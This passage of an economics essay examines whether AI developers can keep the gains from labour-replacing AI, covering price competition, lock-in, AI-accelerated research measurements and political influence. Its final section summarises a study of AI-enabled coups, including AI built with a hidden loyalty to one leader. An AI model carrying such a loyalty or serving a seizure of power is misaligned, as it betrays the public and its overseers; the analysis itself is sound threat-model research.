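The eight-month figure is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how quickly the cost of training a model to a given standard halves, applied here to the cost of running it. The shares compare well with Nordhaus's 7%, but they don't last. When the leader's cost drops from $6,000 to $3,000, the value of a six-month lead drops from about $4,090 a job to about $2,050, because rivals' costs have halved too. If costs halve every eight months, the rent on that job shrinks by about 65% a year, compared with the 20% Nordhaus assumed. A closed rival one month behind would also cut the 8% in the table to 1%.

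A developer in this position has to keep finding new work for AI to do. For a few months after a model first masters a kind of work, no open-weight model can do it, so the developer competes only with human workers and the other leading developers. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3% of what it would otherwise have earned, while its revenue grew by $5.4 billion. The company's growth also depends on having one of the best models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links its slower growth in the third quarter to a period when customers liked its models less and OpenAI's newest model was impressive. He reads the prospectus as a bet on AI that improves AI.

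### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If *C* is the cost of producing a given amount, and two firms would split the total *Q* into *Q₁* and *Q₂*, the condition is:

*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q₁*) + *C*(*Q₂*)

Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion a year to answer every user's requests. One firm would spend $6 billion in the first year. Two firms sharing the users would each have to train a model, so together they would spend $7 billion.

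The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), argue that savings of this kind could tip the market toward a few firms. The savings are larger for a general purpose technology because a developer can spread the same training cost over coding, translation and customer service, while Owens could spread the cost of his bottle machine only over bottles. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania made a similar argument in 2022, adding that a popular product collects more data from its users, which makes it better and attracts still more users.

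Goldstein and Salib give three main reasons to doubt that AI will go this way. The first is that training costs little compared with the size of the market. They cite a speculative estimate of $1 billion for training GPT-5, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. Two firms can easily survive in a market that size, even if a single firm could serve it at a slightly lower cost.

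Goldstein and Salib's second reason is that followers pay much less than leaders. If the cost of training to a given standard halves every eight months, a $1 billion model costs $125 million to match two years later. They compare this to the railroads. If the cost of laying track had fallen that fast, a competitor could have built a second line a few years after the first for a fraction of the price. Because a model's performance also rises slowly with the computing used to train it, a follower that spends far less ends up only slightly behind.

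The third reason is that chats with users add little to model progress. Until about 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them on more human-written text. Now they rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems with checkable answers and software strengthens whatever produced the right ones. Progress depends on how well engineers design those problems. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could matter again if AI has to learn physical trades, such as an electrician's, by watching people work.

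The first reason is the weakest because Goldstein and Salib compare revenue with the cost of one training run, while a developer that wants to stay in the lead has to keep training new models and paying for research. They attribute the leading developers' losses mostly to spending on research, development and growth. Much of that spending is the kind of fixed cost that the natural monopoly argument is about. OpenAI's spending of $21 billion in one quarter suggests that only a few firms can afford to compete for first place, and perhaps fewer in future.

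The second reason holds up better. A developer that drove every other leading firm out of business would still face followers a few months behind. The evidence is therefore consistent with a market of very few leaders and many followers. The followers limit what the leaders can charge for any ability more than a few months old. If their lag grew from months to years, Korinek and Vipra's warning would become much more serious.

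Goldstein and Salib describe one possible future in which strong competition keeps AI developers' profits small. In it, world output reaches $672 trillion in 2045, and four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy. Each takes in $10 trillion a year but keeps only 1% as profit, so their combined profit is $400 billion, or about 0.06% of world output. They warn that another company in the supply chain, such as a chip maker, might take the gains instead.

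### Owners of what stays scarce

Catalini argues that when an invention is easy to copy, the profits usually go to whoever owns its complementary assets, and the inventor may get very little.

Catalini's main historical case is the Pennsylvania Railroad, the world's largest freight carrier in 1876. Most of the oil it carried belonged to one customer, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil. When a company affiliated with the railroad began refining oil, Rockefeller moved his freight to other lines. The Pennsylvania cut its prices so far that it sometimes paid shippers more than it charged them. A strike in 1877 then drained its funds, and Standard Oil bought the affiliate's assets. Within months, Standard was collecting 20 cents a barrel from the railroad, even on its competitors' oil. Although the railroad owned the track, Standard had the stronger position because it could send its freight elsewhere.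 Catalini thinks a large company with valuable data and a lot of work for AI is in a similar position today.

By Catalini's account, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees the scarcity elsewhere, arguing that if open-weight models took over the market, chips and computing infrastructure would become natural sources of concentration. Downloading a model costs almost nothing, but running it for millions of users takes data centers full of chips, so if models were free, the owners of those data centers would hold the only scarce part. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it sells closed models, but chip and cloud suppliers' profits give the argument some support.

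Catalini replies that a hardware shortage tends to end on its own, because everyone can see it and high prices attract investment in new capacity. Large buyers are also looking for other sources, and some are designing their own chips. Anthropic, for example, gets its computing systems from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Advanced Micro Devices.

This reply is fairly convincing about chip designers and cloud companies, at least over several years, but less so about manufacturing. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes advanced chips for all four of Anthropic's suppliers. Narayanan and Kapur treat chip manufacturing as one of only two industries of this kind that have escaped thin profits, and they credit TSMC's near-monopoly for this. TSMC's high profits have led competitors to invest, but so far they have not ended its lead.

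Catalini also expects user firms to keep more of the gains. A bank or hospital group can train an open-weight model on records that no AI developer has, and match the leading models on the tasks it cares about at a lower cost. He expects developers to earn good margins only on the most demanding work, such as cybersecurity and medicine, where a small advantage is worth a lot. He thinks only strict regulation could reverse this. If only the largest developers could afford to comply, or if the law limited what open-weight models may do, regulation would itself become a scarce asset for those developers.

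### Moving into the customer's software

Narayanan and Kapur agree that selling access to models is a poor business in the long run. Competition between identical products drives the price down to cost. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to eliminate the profit. AI models fit the theory unusually well, because the leading ones perform similarly, public benchmarks make them easy to compare, and a developer can serve the whole world from its own data centers. Few other markets fit it well, since products differ and customers dislike switching.

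Forecasters expect companies to invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Narayanan and Kapur estimate that at a profit margin of only 5%, the industry would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year to recover that investment within five years. The higher figure is more than a quarter of world output.

The history of infrastructure businesses gives AI developers little reason for optimism. Airlines typically earn profits of 2% to 4% of revenue, and the telecom companies that laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s helped erase about $2 trillion in stock market value. Business software companies, by contrast, have kept gross margins (revenue minus the direct cost of providing the product) of 75% or more for decades. Their customers build records and routines around the software, which makes it slow and risky to replace.

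Narayanan and Kapur's colleague Mihir Kshirsagar disputes part of this history. He thinks railroads, electricity and telephone companies failed to keep the gains mainly because governments regulated them. Bell's case partly supports his view, since regulators limited its rates for 63 years while its network kept rivals out. If he is right, AI developers could keep more of the gains than the railroads did for as long as nobody regulates their prices.

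Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to make their lasting profits from products built on top of the models. Most of Anthropic's revenue still comes from charging for tokens, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), but many of its customers now use its coding program, Claude Code, which is harder to replace than a model alone. OpenAI has long earned most of its money from ChatGPT. Both companies also want their systems to work inside their customers' records and software.

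The most ambitious version is the "digital worker", an AI system that belongs to a team as an employee would. Anthropic launched one called Claude Tag in June 2026. Such a system would gradually learn how a company operates, including things that nobody has written down. If the company could not transfer that knowledge to a competitor's system, replacing the digital worker would be expensive. The developer could then raise its price toward the cost of retraining a replacement, even if other models were just as good. United Shoe Machinery's leases and repair service similarly made its machines hard to replace, and its control of the market lasted about seventy years.

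Lock-in would also make it easier to charge for results, for example with a fee for each customer complaint that the AI resolves. Few developers can do that yet, because they can't see enough of their customers' businesses to measure the results. A fee per complaint also invites cheating, since customers can put three problems into one complaint and developers can close complaints they haven't solved. Boulton and Watt had similar trouble with their fee for saved coal.

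Several things limit AI developers' ability to lock in customers. Most of the records the developers need are in software from established companies such as Salesforce and SAP. Microsoft and Google can add AI to office programs that businesses already pay for, so a separate AI product looks like an extra expense. Large customers can insist on contracts that let them take their data and settings elsewhere. If open standards let any AI system connect to the same business software, much of the lock-in would disappear.

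The evidence so far doesn't show whether developers will succeed. Anthropic had about 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000 a year in September 2026, up from 950 a year earlier, but most of them haven't yet had to decide whether to renew after a price rise. Developers that move into finance, law and design also compete with some of their own customers. Catalini expects those customers to respond by running open-weight models themselves.

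## Could labor-replacing AI break the historical pattern?

Owners of earlier technologies lost much of their gain because outsiders improved the technology, developed alternatives, or worked out how to use it. Cornish engineers improved the steam engine after Watt's patent expired, the bottle makers that Owens had shut out paid for the gob feeder, and factory managers worked out how to arrange a floor around electric motors. Those earlier machines could not improve themselves or plan their own use. AI that does the work of engineers and managers might do both, and its owner could then keep gains that used to go to other people.

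The same ability would help competitors. A rival with similar AI could copy the leader or design around its work much faster than the bottle makers did, so an owner would gain a lasting advantage only if its AI stayed well ahead of everyone else's. It might stay ahead by using AI to speed up its own research, keeping its best model to itself and taking over its customers' industries, or spending its profits on computing power that nobody else can afford.

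### AI that improves AI

Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems building better AI systems. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements of how much of their research their models do. Anthropic's figures below come from its *When AI builds itself* and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and, for the choice of research steps, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI's come from its *Research acceleration* (2026) and, for success rates, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task.

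| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's new code written by its model, Claude | A few percent (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1 (2024) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| How often Claude's choice of the next research step held up against a human researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
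| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI agents' working time per human workday | Under 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (August 2026) |
| Tasks of two to four hours that OpenAI's agents completed alone | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Tasks of four to eight hours that they completed alone | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

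The companies produced all these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much work Claude led. Several of the figures measure activity, which can grow without much progress. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. In the six months to July, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI estimates that the agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users.

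Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, put Anthropic's figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation, which assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no longer than necessary.

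Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same amount, because they have to wait for experiments that need computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that about fivefold would be enough. The estimates differ so much because nobody has measured how well extra thinking can replace extra computing power.

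The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

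Even a real doubling would widen Anthropic's lead only if its rivals sped up less. Suppose the rivals trail by six months and the leader starts to improve twice as fast as they do. Rivals would then need 18 months to match the abilities the leader reaches a year from now, and 30 months to match those it reaches two years from now. If every developer doubled its speed, the lead would shrink to three months, because rivals would make the same progress in half the time. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and OpenAI also reports a speed-up, so the 2026 evidence looks more like a shared acceleration than a widening lead.

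A widening lead would also do little to support the price of work that rivals can already do. In the previous section's example, the leader did a $60,000 job for $6,000, its rivals did it for about $10,090, and the leader earned about $4,090. If the leader's costs then halved every four months and its rivals' every eight, a year later the job would cost the leader $750 and its rivals about $3,570. The ratio of its rivals' costs to its own would have nearly tripled, but its rent on the job would have fallen to about $2,820.

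### Entering the customers' industries

An owner could stop selling its best model and use it to run its own businesses, which would let it keep the gains that now go to its customers. But a sole owner has little left to gain from this if it can already charge nearly the full wage of the workers the model replaces.

Suppose an insurance claims industry has 1,000 jobs that cost $60,000 a year each, and AI can do each one for $6,000. The firm that controls the AI would enter as a newcomer, with costs that established firms don't have, say $10,000 a job to win customers and learn the trade, plus $5 million a year for offices and licences. If it keeps the AI to itself and slightly undercuts the firms that still employ people, it earns about $44,000 a job before the $5 million.

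| Situation | Profit from selling access to the whole industry | Market share at which entering pays better |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay just under $60,000 a job | $54 million | None, since even the whole market brings only $39 million |
| Customers pay $24,000 | $18 million | 52% |
| Customers pay only $10,000, though no rival sells similar AI | $4 million | 20% |
| Customers pay $10,000 because a rival sells AI at that price | $4 million | None, since the newcomer's cost is $16,000 a job |

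The AI's owner gains by entering an industry itself when nobody else has the same ability and the owner can't charge for its full value. That value might be hard to measure or might come from reorganizing the whole business. The owner might also fear that rivals will train their own models on the answers it sells. But if a rival sells AI that is nearly as good, the established firms can use that, and the owner gains nothing by entering.

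A developer could gain more by using its AI to invent things than by taking over existing work. If the AI found a new drug or battery material during a six-month lead, the developer could apply for a patent, which can protect a product for many years after the lead has gone. Makers of electric motors had no such claim on what their customers invented. The developer would still need trials, factories and official approval, and other developers would be racing to make the same discoveries.

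The risk of losing customers is a strong reason not to enter. Suppose an owner sells access to 100 industries of this size for $18 million each. If it enters claims handling and wins 60% of the market, it earns $21.4 million there, a gain of $3.4 million. The other 99 industries bring it $1.78 billion, and managers there now have reason to fear that it will enter their industries next. Losing 0.2% of those sales would erase the gain. Rockefeller took his freight elsewhere when the Pennsylvania Railroad's affiliate began refining oil. A sole owner would face less of this risk, because its customers would have no other supplier.

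Many industries also need things that AI can't supply quickly. An insurer must hold enough money to pay claims, and a mine needs ore and a right to dig. Hospitals, banks and law firms need licences and people who can answer for mistakes in court. Customers may prefer a firm with a long record when a mistake could cost them their savings. Arkwright stayed rich by running his own cotton mills, but he entered only one industry, and he could afford the buildings. An AI developer would find it easiest to enter software, advertising or design, where it needs little besides its model and computers.

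### Profits that buy computing power

A developer with more revenue can rent more computing power, which lets it train a better model and serve more customers. If that brings in still more revenue, a small lead could grow. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

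The most detailed model of such a loop is in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organization RAND. The model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, that can each use AI in place of any worker. The leader has a "decisive economic advantage" when its lead reinforces itself, so that nothing the follower can realistically do will close the gap in time to matter.

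The model follows the gaps between the blocs in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much of it they use), hardware (how much they can run) and income. It measures each gap as a logarithm, so zero means equality. In some versions it also follows ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in technology gap = *λx* × technology gap + *β* × deployment gap

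change in deployment gap = *ρ* × technology gap + *λz* × deployment gap − a penalty if hardware is short

change in hardware gap = *μ* × income gap + *λh* × hardware gap

The three *λ* terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative value means the gap closes as followers copy and invest, and at −0.14 it halves in about five years. The other terms link the gaps. The leader learns to improve AI by using it widely (*β*), better AI gets used more (*ρ*), and higher income pays for more hardware (*μ*). If hardware is short, the leader learns only from the AI it can run.

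A gap can widen by itself under any of these conditions:

- *λx* > 0. The technology gap grows on its own because better AI speeds up AI research. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.
- *β* × *ρ* > *λx* × *λz*. Use improves the technology, and better technology spreads use, faster than both gaps close. This applies when hardware is plentiful.
- *β* × *μ* > *λx* × (*λh* + *μ*). Income buys hardware, and running more AI improves the technology, faster than followers catch up. This applies when hardware is scarce.

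Whether the gap widens or closes can depend on whether hardware is scarce. One of Sytsma's examples sets all three *λ* at −0.15, with *β* at 0.2, *ρ* at 0.4 and *μ* at 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the gap would widen, because 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 is larger than 0.15 × 0.15, which is about 0.02. With scarce hardware, it closes, because 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 is smaller than 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The follower caught up in 20% to 24% of them, depending on how long the head start lasted and how fast capital moved. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs. In the remaining runs the gap was widening so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

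These percentages mostly reflect the ranges that Sytsma chose. The simulations drew *λx* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of them assumed an intelligence explosion. Explosions account for 96% of the cases that reached a 100-fold gap. The top of the range assumes that a quarter of the leader's research speed-up never reaches its followers, which no data can yet test. If followers soon learned everything, *λx* would not be positive, and the main route to dominance would disappear.

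In the model, followers still catch up if ideas spread quickly and the links between the gaps are weak. Sytsma also tested interventions in which a follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware once the leader is five times richer. A medium-strength package of these measures prevented the 100-fold gap in about 68% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of those with one.

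A firm is in a weaker position than a bloc of countries because it keeps only part of the gains from its AI. As a rough translation from blocs to firms, suppose a firm's reinvestment term is *μ* times its share of the gains. If each *λ* is −0.14 and *μ* is 0.05, a bloc that keeps all the gains pulls ahead under scarce hardware when *β* is above about 0.25. A firm that keeps a third of the gains needs a *β* above 1.04, just outside the range of 0 to 1 that Sytsma considered, and one that keeps 7% needs about 5.5. With these values, reinvested profits make a firm dominant only if it already keeps a large share of the gains.

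Investors can make up for missing profits, as they have for OpenAI and Anthropic, but they can also fund a firm that is behind. Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Anthropic started behind and had overtaken OpenAI by the second quarter of 2026, which is evidence against the idea that revenue and computing power keep the leading firm ahead.

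### If several firms have similar AI

All three routes to a lasting lead depend on one firm having something the others lack. One argument against such a lead is that AI research will make the leading models more alike. Developers buy similar chips and train on much of the same text. If each has an AI that is good at improving software, each will find nearly the same improvements, and the leader will run out of easy ones first. Two developers with similar models would then be enough to push the price down to cost, as in the Bertrand paradox, even without open-weight models. Developers might then earn less from AI that can do every job than a cigarette-rolling machine earned its owner.

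This argument is weakest on timing, because other developers might take many years to match the leader's software, and the leader could earn a great deal before then. In the earlier example of a sole owner replacing 10 million workers, the rents were $460 billion a year, so even six months would be worth $230 billion, though few firms could replace their staff that fast. The argument also fails if the sellers agree on prices, as the lamp makers did.

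If competition does push the price of AI down to its cost, the profits move to whatever the AI still needs. Besides the chips, data and other complementary assets covered in previous sections, that could include people to check its work. Suppose AI does the $60,000 job for $6,000, but a person has to spend $6,000 worth of time each year checking it. The total cost is $12,000, half of it for checking. If the AI's cost drops to $600, the total drops only to $6,600, and checking is 91% of it.

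Checking could stay expensive because people can read only a limited amount while AI keeps producing more. New checkers also become harder to train once AI does the simple tasks beginners used to learn on. The gains would then go to people and firms that can certify a result, keep trustworthy records of how it was made, or insure a customer against mistakes. Computers can already check mathematical proofs cheaply, but the faults in a bad pension plan may take twenty years to appear. If AI became good and trustworthy enough to check other AI, checking would no longer be scarce either.

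Scarcity would also shape what people buy once AI can do almost all work. A household with an income of $60,000 might spend $50,000 on things AI will learn to make and $10,000 on everything else. If the price of the AI-made things falls by 90% and the household buys three times as much of them, it spends $15,000 on them and has $45,000 left for things AI can't make more of, such as a house by the sea, or care and music that people value because a person provides them. Sellers of AI-made goods would receive a quarter of the household's income, down from five sixths, even though the household has more of everything. Landowners and people whose presence is part of the service would receive more.

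A sole owner could avoid this by keeping its prices high, as in the model of Athey and Scott Morton, so the argument works only if there is competition. A rich developer could also buy the land, mines and power stations. But if other investors also expect these assets to become scarce, their prices would already reflect that.

### Signs that would tell the cases apart

| What to watch | If one owner is pulling ahead | If competition is wearing the gains away |
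|---|---|---|
| Time until rivals match a new ability | Grows from months to years | Stays at months or shrinks |
| Research speed-up | Much larger at one developer | Similar at all the leading developers |
| Price of an ability that is a year old | Stays close to what a person costs | Keeps falling toward the cost of running it |
| The best models | Developers keep them for their own businesses | Developers sell them soon after training |
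| Computing power | One developer's share keeps rising | The largest share changes hands |
| Profits | Collect at one AI developer | Collect at chip makers, power companies, data owners and insurers |

Most of the evidence from 2026 fits the right-hand column, but it comes from a period when AI still needed human direction for most research. The signs could change quickly if it no longer did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

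Research speed is the hardest sign to observe from outside because developers keep it secret. Two of them have begun to publish one useful measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI released its record in November 2026, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) followed with Anthropic's. Both companies wanted a way to slow development together if it became dangerous, but the records could also show whether one of them is pulling ahead. They would not show a lead gained in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

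Prices are easier to observe. If a developer raised the price of a year-old model toward the wage of the worker it replaces and kept its customers, that would be strong evidence that the developer no longer had effective rivals.

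## When would AI profits turn into political power?

An AI owner that could keep its prices close to human wages would be extremely rich, but wealth alone doesn't let a firm govern anyone. Profits could turn into political power in three ways. The owner could spend its profits on influence. A state could come to depend on the owner for taxes, defense or public services. Or workers could lose the leverage they get from being able to stop work.

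Workers could lose that leverage even without a monopoly. In Jackson and Kanik's model, competing developers that sell AI at cost displace workers faster than a sole owner does, so the market that is best for consumers could also weaken workers' political power soonest.

Owners of earlier technologies mostly used politics to protect their monopolies rather than to try to run the country. Watt got Parliament to lengthen his patent, Arkwright asked for the same and failed, and Bell accepted rate regulation and kept its monopoly.

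### Why AI might be different

The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives four reasons why AI could upset politics more than earlier machines did:

- Earlier machines took over physical work, and displaced workers could move to jobs that needed more thought. AI takes over the thinking, so there may be no better jobs to move to.
- One AI system can do many kinds of work, which gives its owner market power in many industries at once.
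- Developers can sell AI anywhere through the internet, so a few companies in the United States and China could supply much of the world's mental labor.
- Governments care about AI for military reasons in peacetime, whereas they took control of ordinary factories only during major wars.

Carvalho derives three processes from these features that could reinforce themselves. Economic concentration could give AI companies political power, elites could stop needing the rest of the population, and people could stop learning skills that AI already has. He calls the result a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He describes how each step could lead to the next, but he doesn't formally model the process or give probabilities. He says only the first process depends on the leading AI companies being hard to catch up with.

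### Spending rents on influence

Past patent owners usually wanted one narrow favor from a few lawmakers, but the AI industry has tried to influence a national election. AI super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American campaigns, spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

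The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favors light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards. In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

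In the general election, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Senate candidate in South Carolina, the most it spent on any competitive race. She lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

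Political spending can still have an effect without winning races. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that AI companies' ability to spend against their opponents hinders talks with their executives, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But politicians fear this spending less when it fails to win races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that candidates backed by the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which they were the favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

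The midterms were a weak test of how much a sole AI owner could influence elections. The AI super PACs spent $79 million, which OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about every six and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026. The sole owner in the earlier example, which replaced 10 million workers, earned $460 billion a year, and 1% of that is 58 times what the super PACs spent. It would also have no rival AI company funding the other side. More money wouldn't guarantee victory, though. Ohio elected Sherrod Brown to the Senate even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out.

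AI could also make persuasion cheaper. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority approval for its policies and can pay to shift public opinion. If the public is split 52 to 48, the elite has to win over only a few percent of people to reverse a decision, so it has a reason to keep the country divided. Cheaper persuasion speeds up this division. If two elites compete, they may increase or reduce division.

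AI companies may gain more from lobbying over the resources AI needs than from trying to influence elections. *Generalized Disruption* (Beraja and Yuchtman 2025) points out that AI threatens the rents of existing firms in many industries and also creates large new rents from things that nobody clearly owned before. Online text had little value as training data until AI developers wanted it. The New York Times sued OpenAI for using its articles, and OpenAI argued that the law allows it. Amazon has lobbied regulators for access to low-altitude airspace for its delivery drones. Unlike Watt, who asked Parliament to extend a patent he already held, AI companies are asking courts and governments to decide who holds the rights. Beraja and Yuchtman expect political conflict over these decisions, in which AI companies or their opponents might use AI to sway public opinion.

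### When a state depends on the owner

Carvalho thinks governments will build up the AI industry themselves, because they want economic growth to pay for pensions and health care and fear falling behind China. He expects them to exempt AI developers from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them, limit competition, and protect their models from spies. Government backing would let the developers borrow cheaply and buy up their suppliers and customers. He sees an early sign of this in President Trump's cancellation of an AI safety order on his first day back in office in 2025.

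Taxes would add to the government's dependence on the firm. In the earlier example, 40 million workers earn $60,000 each, and a 20% tax on their wages raises $480 billion a year. After the AI's sole owner replaces 10 million of them and pay drops to $52,000, the wage tax raises $416 billion and the same tax on the owner's rents raises $92 billion. That one firm pays 18% of the total, or about 34% if its AI can do 25 million of the jobs. A government would be reluctant to do anything that might drive such a firm abroad. Carvalho expects AI companies to get a say in government spending in return for their taxes.

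The owner could also refuse to serve a customer. If a country's hospitals, banks and tax office all ran on one firm's AI, cutting off access would work like a general strike. Carvalho adds that the firm could quietly give worse service to people it disliked, who would find this hard to prove. So when AI replaces workers under a sole owner, the power to stop work passes from the workers to the owner.

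If several developers sell similar AI, nobody has that power, because customers can switch. The leading developers are close enough today that Carvalho's first process would have little effect. He gives two reasons why this might not last. Governments could restrict open-weight models for security reasons, which would protect the largest companies from competition. Or firms that sell applications built on AI could gain the power, as Google and Amazon did after the internet boom, though many investors had expected the makers of network equipment to win.

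Oil-producing countries show what can happen to citizens when a state no longer depends on taxing their wages. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI by the token, argues that such states lose their reason to look after their people, and that governments should pass AI taxes before the same happens to them. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on their citizens, so the paper goes too far in saying that most citizens there live in abject poverty, but they do have little say in how their country is run. Norway already had a strong parliament and a working tax system when it found oil, and it kept both, which supports the argument for acting early.

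The oil companies did not end up ruling these countries. The governments of Venezuela and Saudi Arabia depended on a private oil industry and responded by taking it over. Venezuela nationalized its industry in 1976, and Saudi Arabia had taken full ownership of its main producer by 1980.

### When workers can't stop work

Workers have won a great deal by being hard to replace. A strike by mule spinners, for example, could stop a whole cotton mill. In April 1919, when the American government was running Bell's telephones, about 8,000 operators in New England went on strike for six days and won higher pay. Neither the government nor Bell, the country's largest monopoly, could connect the calls without them. Automatic exchanges later replaced most operators.

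Carvalho argues that elites' dependence on workers gave workers much more than wages. European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly to prevent strikes and riots, which threatened production as well as their own safety. They also had a selfish reason to support schools and public health, because they needed capable workers. If AI and robots could do the work, that reason would disappear, and so would any selfish reason to pay for a basic income.

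His most extreme example is a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, spends the money on food, clothes and servants, and pays tax at each step. With capable robots, it could use the factory to build household robots that grow its food and clean its house. The family would then need no workers or customers, and there would be no sales for the state to tax.

Workers might also become easier to replace because they stop learning. If an AI already beats 85% of programmers, fewer students will learn programming, and the same AI might then beat 95% of the next generation without improving.

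Retired people can't strike and employers don't need them, yet they get large pensions, which is a problem for this argument. Carvalho himself notes that poverty among elderly Americans fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, a drop that economists have attributed entirely to higher Social Security benefits, and that abolishing the program would be politically dangerous. So votes can win a share of income without the threat of a strike. But the government still needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers of working age, and many of them expect to draw a pension themselves. Nobody has yet seen whether votes are enough to win a share of income when hardly anyone's work is needed.

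In the near term, workers displaced by AI may have more political influence than those displaced by earlier waves of automation. Beraja and Yuchtman note that generative AI threatens well-paid office workers, who have more political power than truck drivers or factory workers. They expect strong pressure on governments to intervene, even though the economic case for helping high earners is weaker. This pressure would be most effective early on, while employers still need many of these workers.

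AI can also make protest harder. Beraja, Yuchtman and two colleagues found that Chinese police buy facial recognition systems after unrest, and that these purchases make further unrest less likely. Autocracies and weak democracies import such systems from China in years when they have unrest at home. San Francisco, by contrast, banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019. Beraja and Yuchtman conclude that AI's effects on work and politics could offset or worsen each other. A government could use AI to find people who need help, or to suppress them when they demand it.

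The modest ambitions of past patent owners are therefore only weakly reassuring. Arkwright needed people to run his mills, and Bell needed its operators. Both also did business under governments that relied on large numbers of soldiers and clerks. AI might remove this dependence on other people, so its owners may not show the same restraint.

### Seizing power with few helpers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the same reasoning to seizing power by force. Anyone who seizes a country needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep the state running and a public that gives in. Many coup attempts have failed because enough of these people refused. If AI did the soldiers' and officials' work, a very small group could seize power without their consent.

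Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three conditions that would make it possible for a small group to gain political power through AI. Institutions might replace staff with AI that obeys one leader instead of the law. Someone might build a hidden loyalty into AI that others then adopt. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. Those who gain power could be people at an AI company, a head of government or military commanders.

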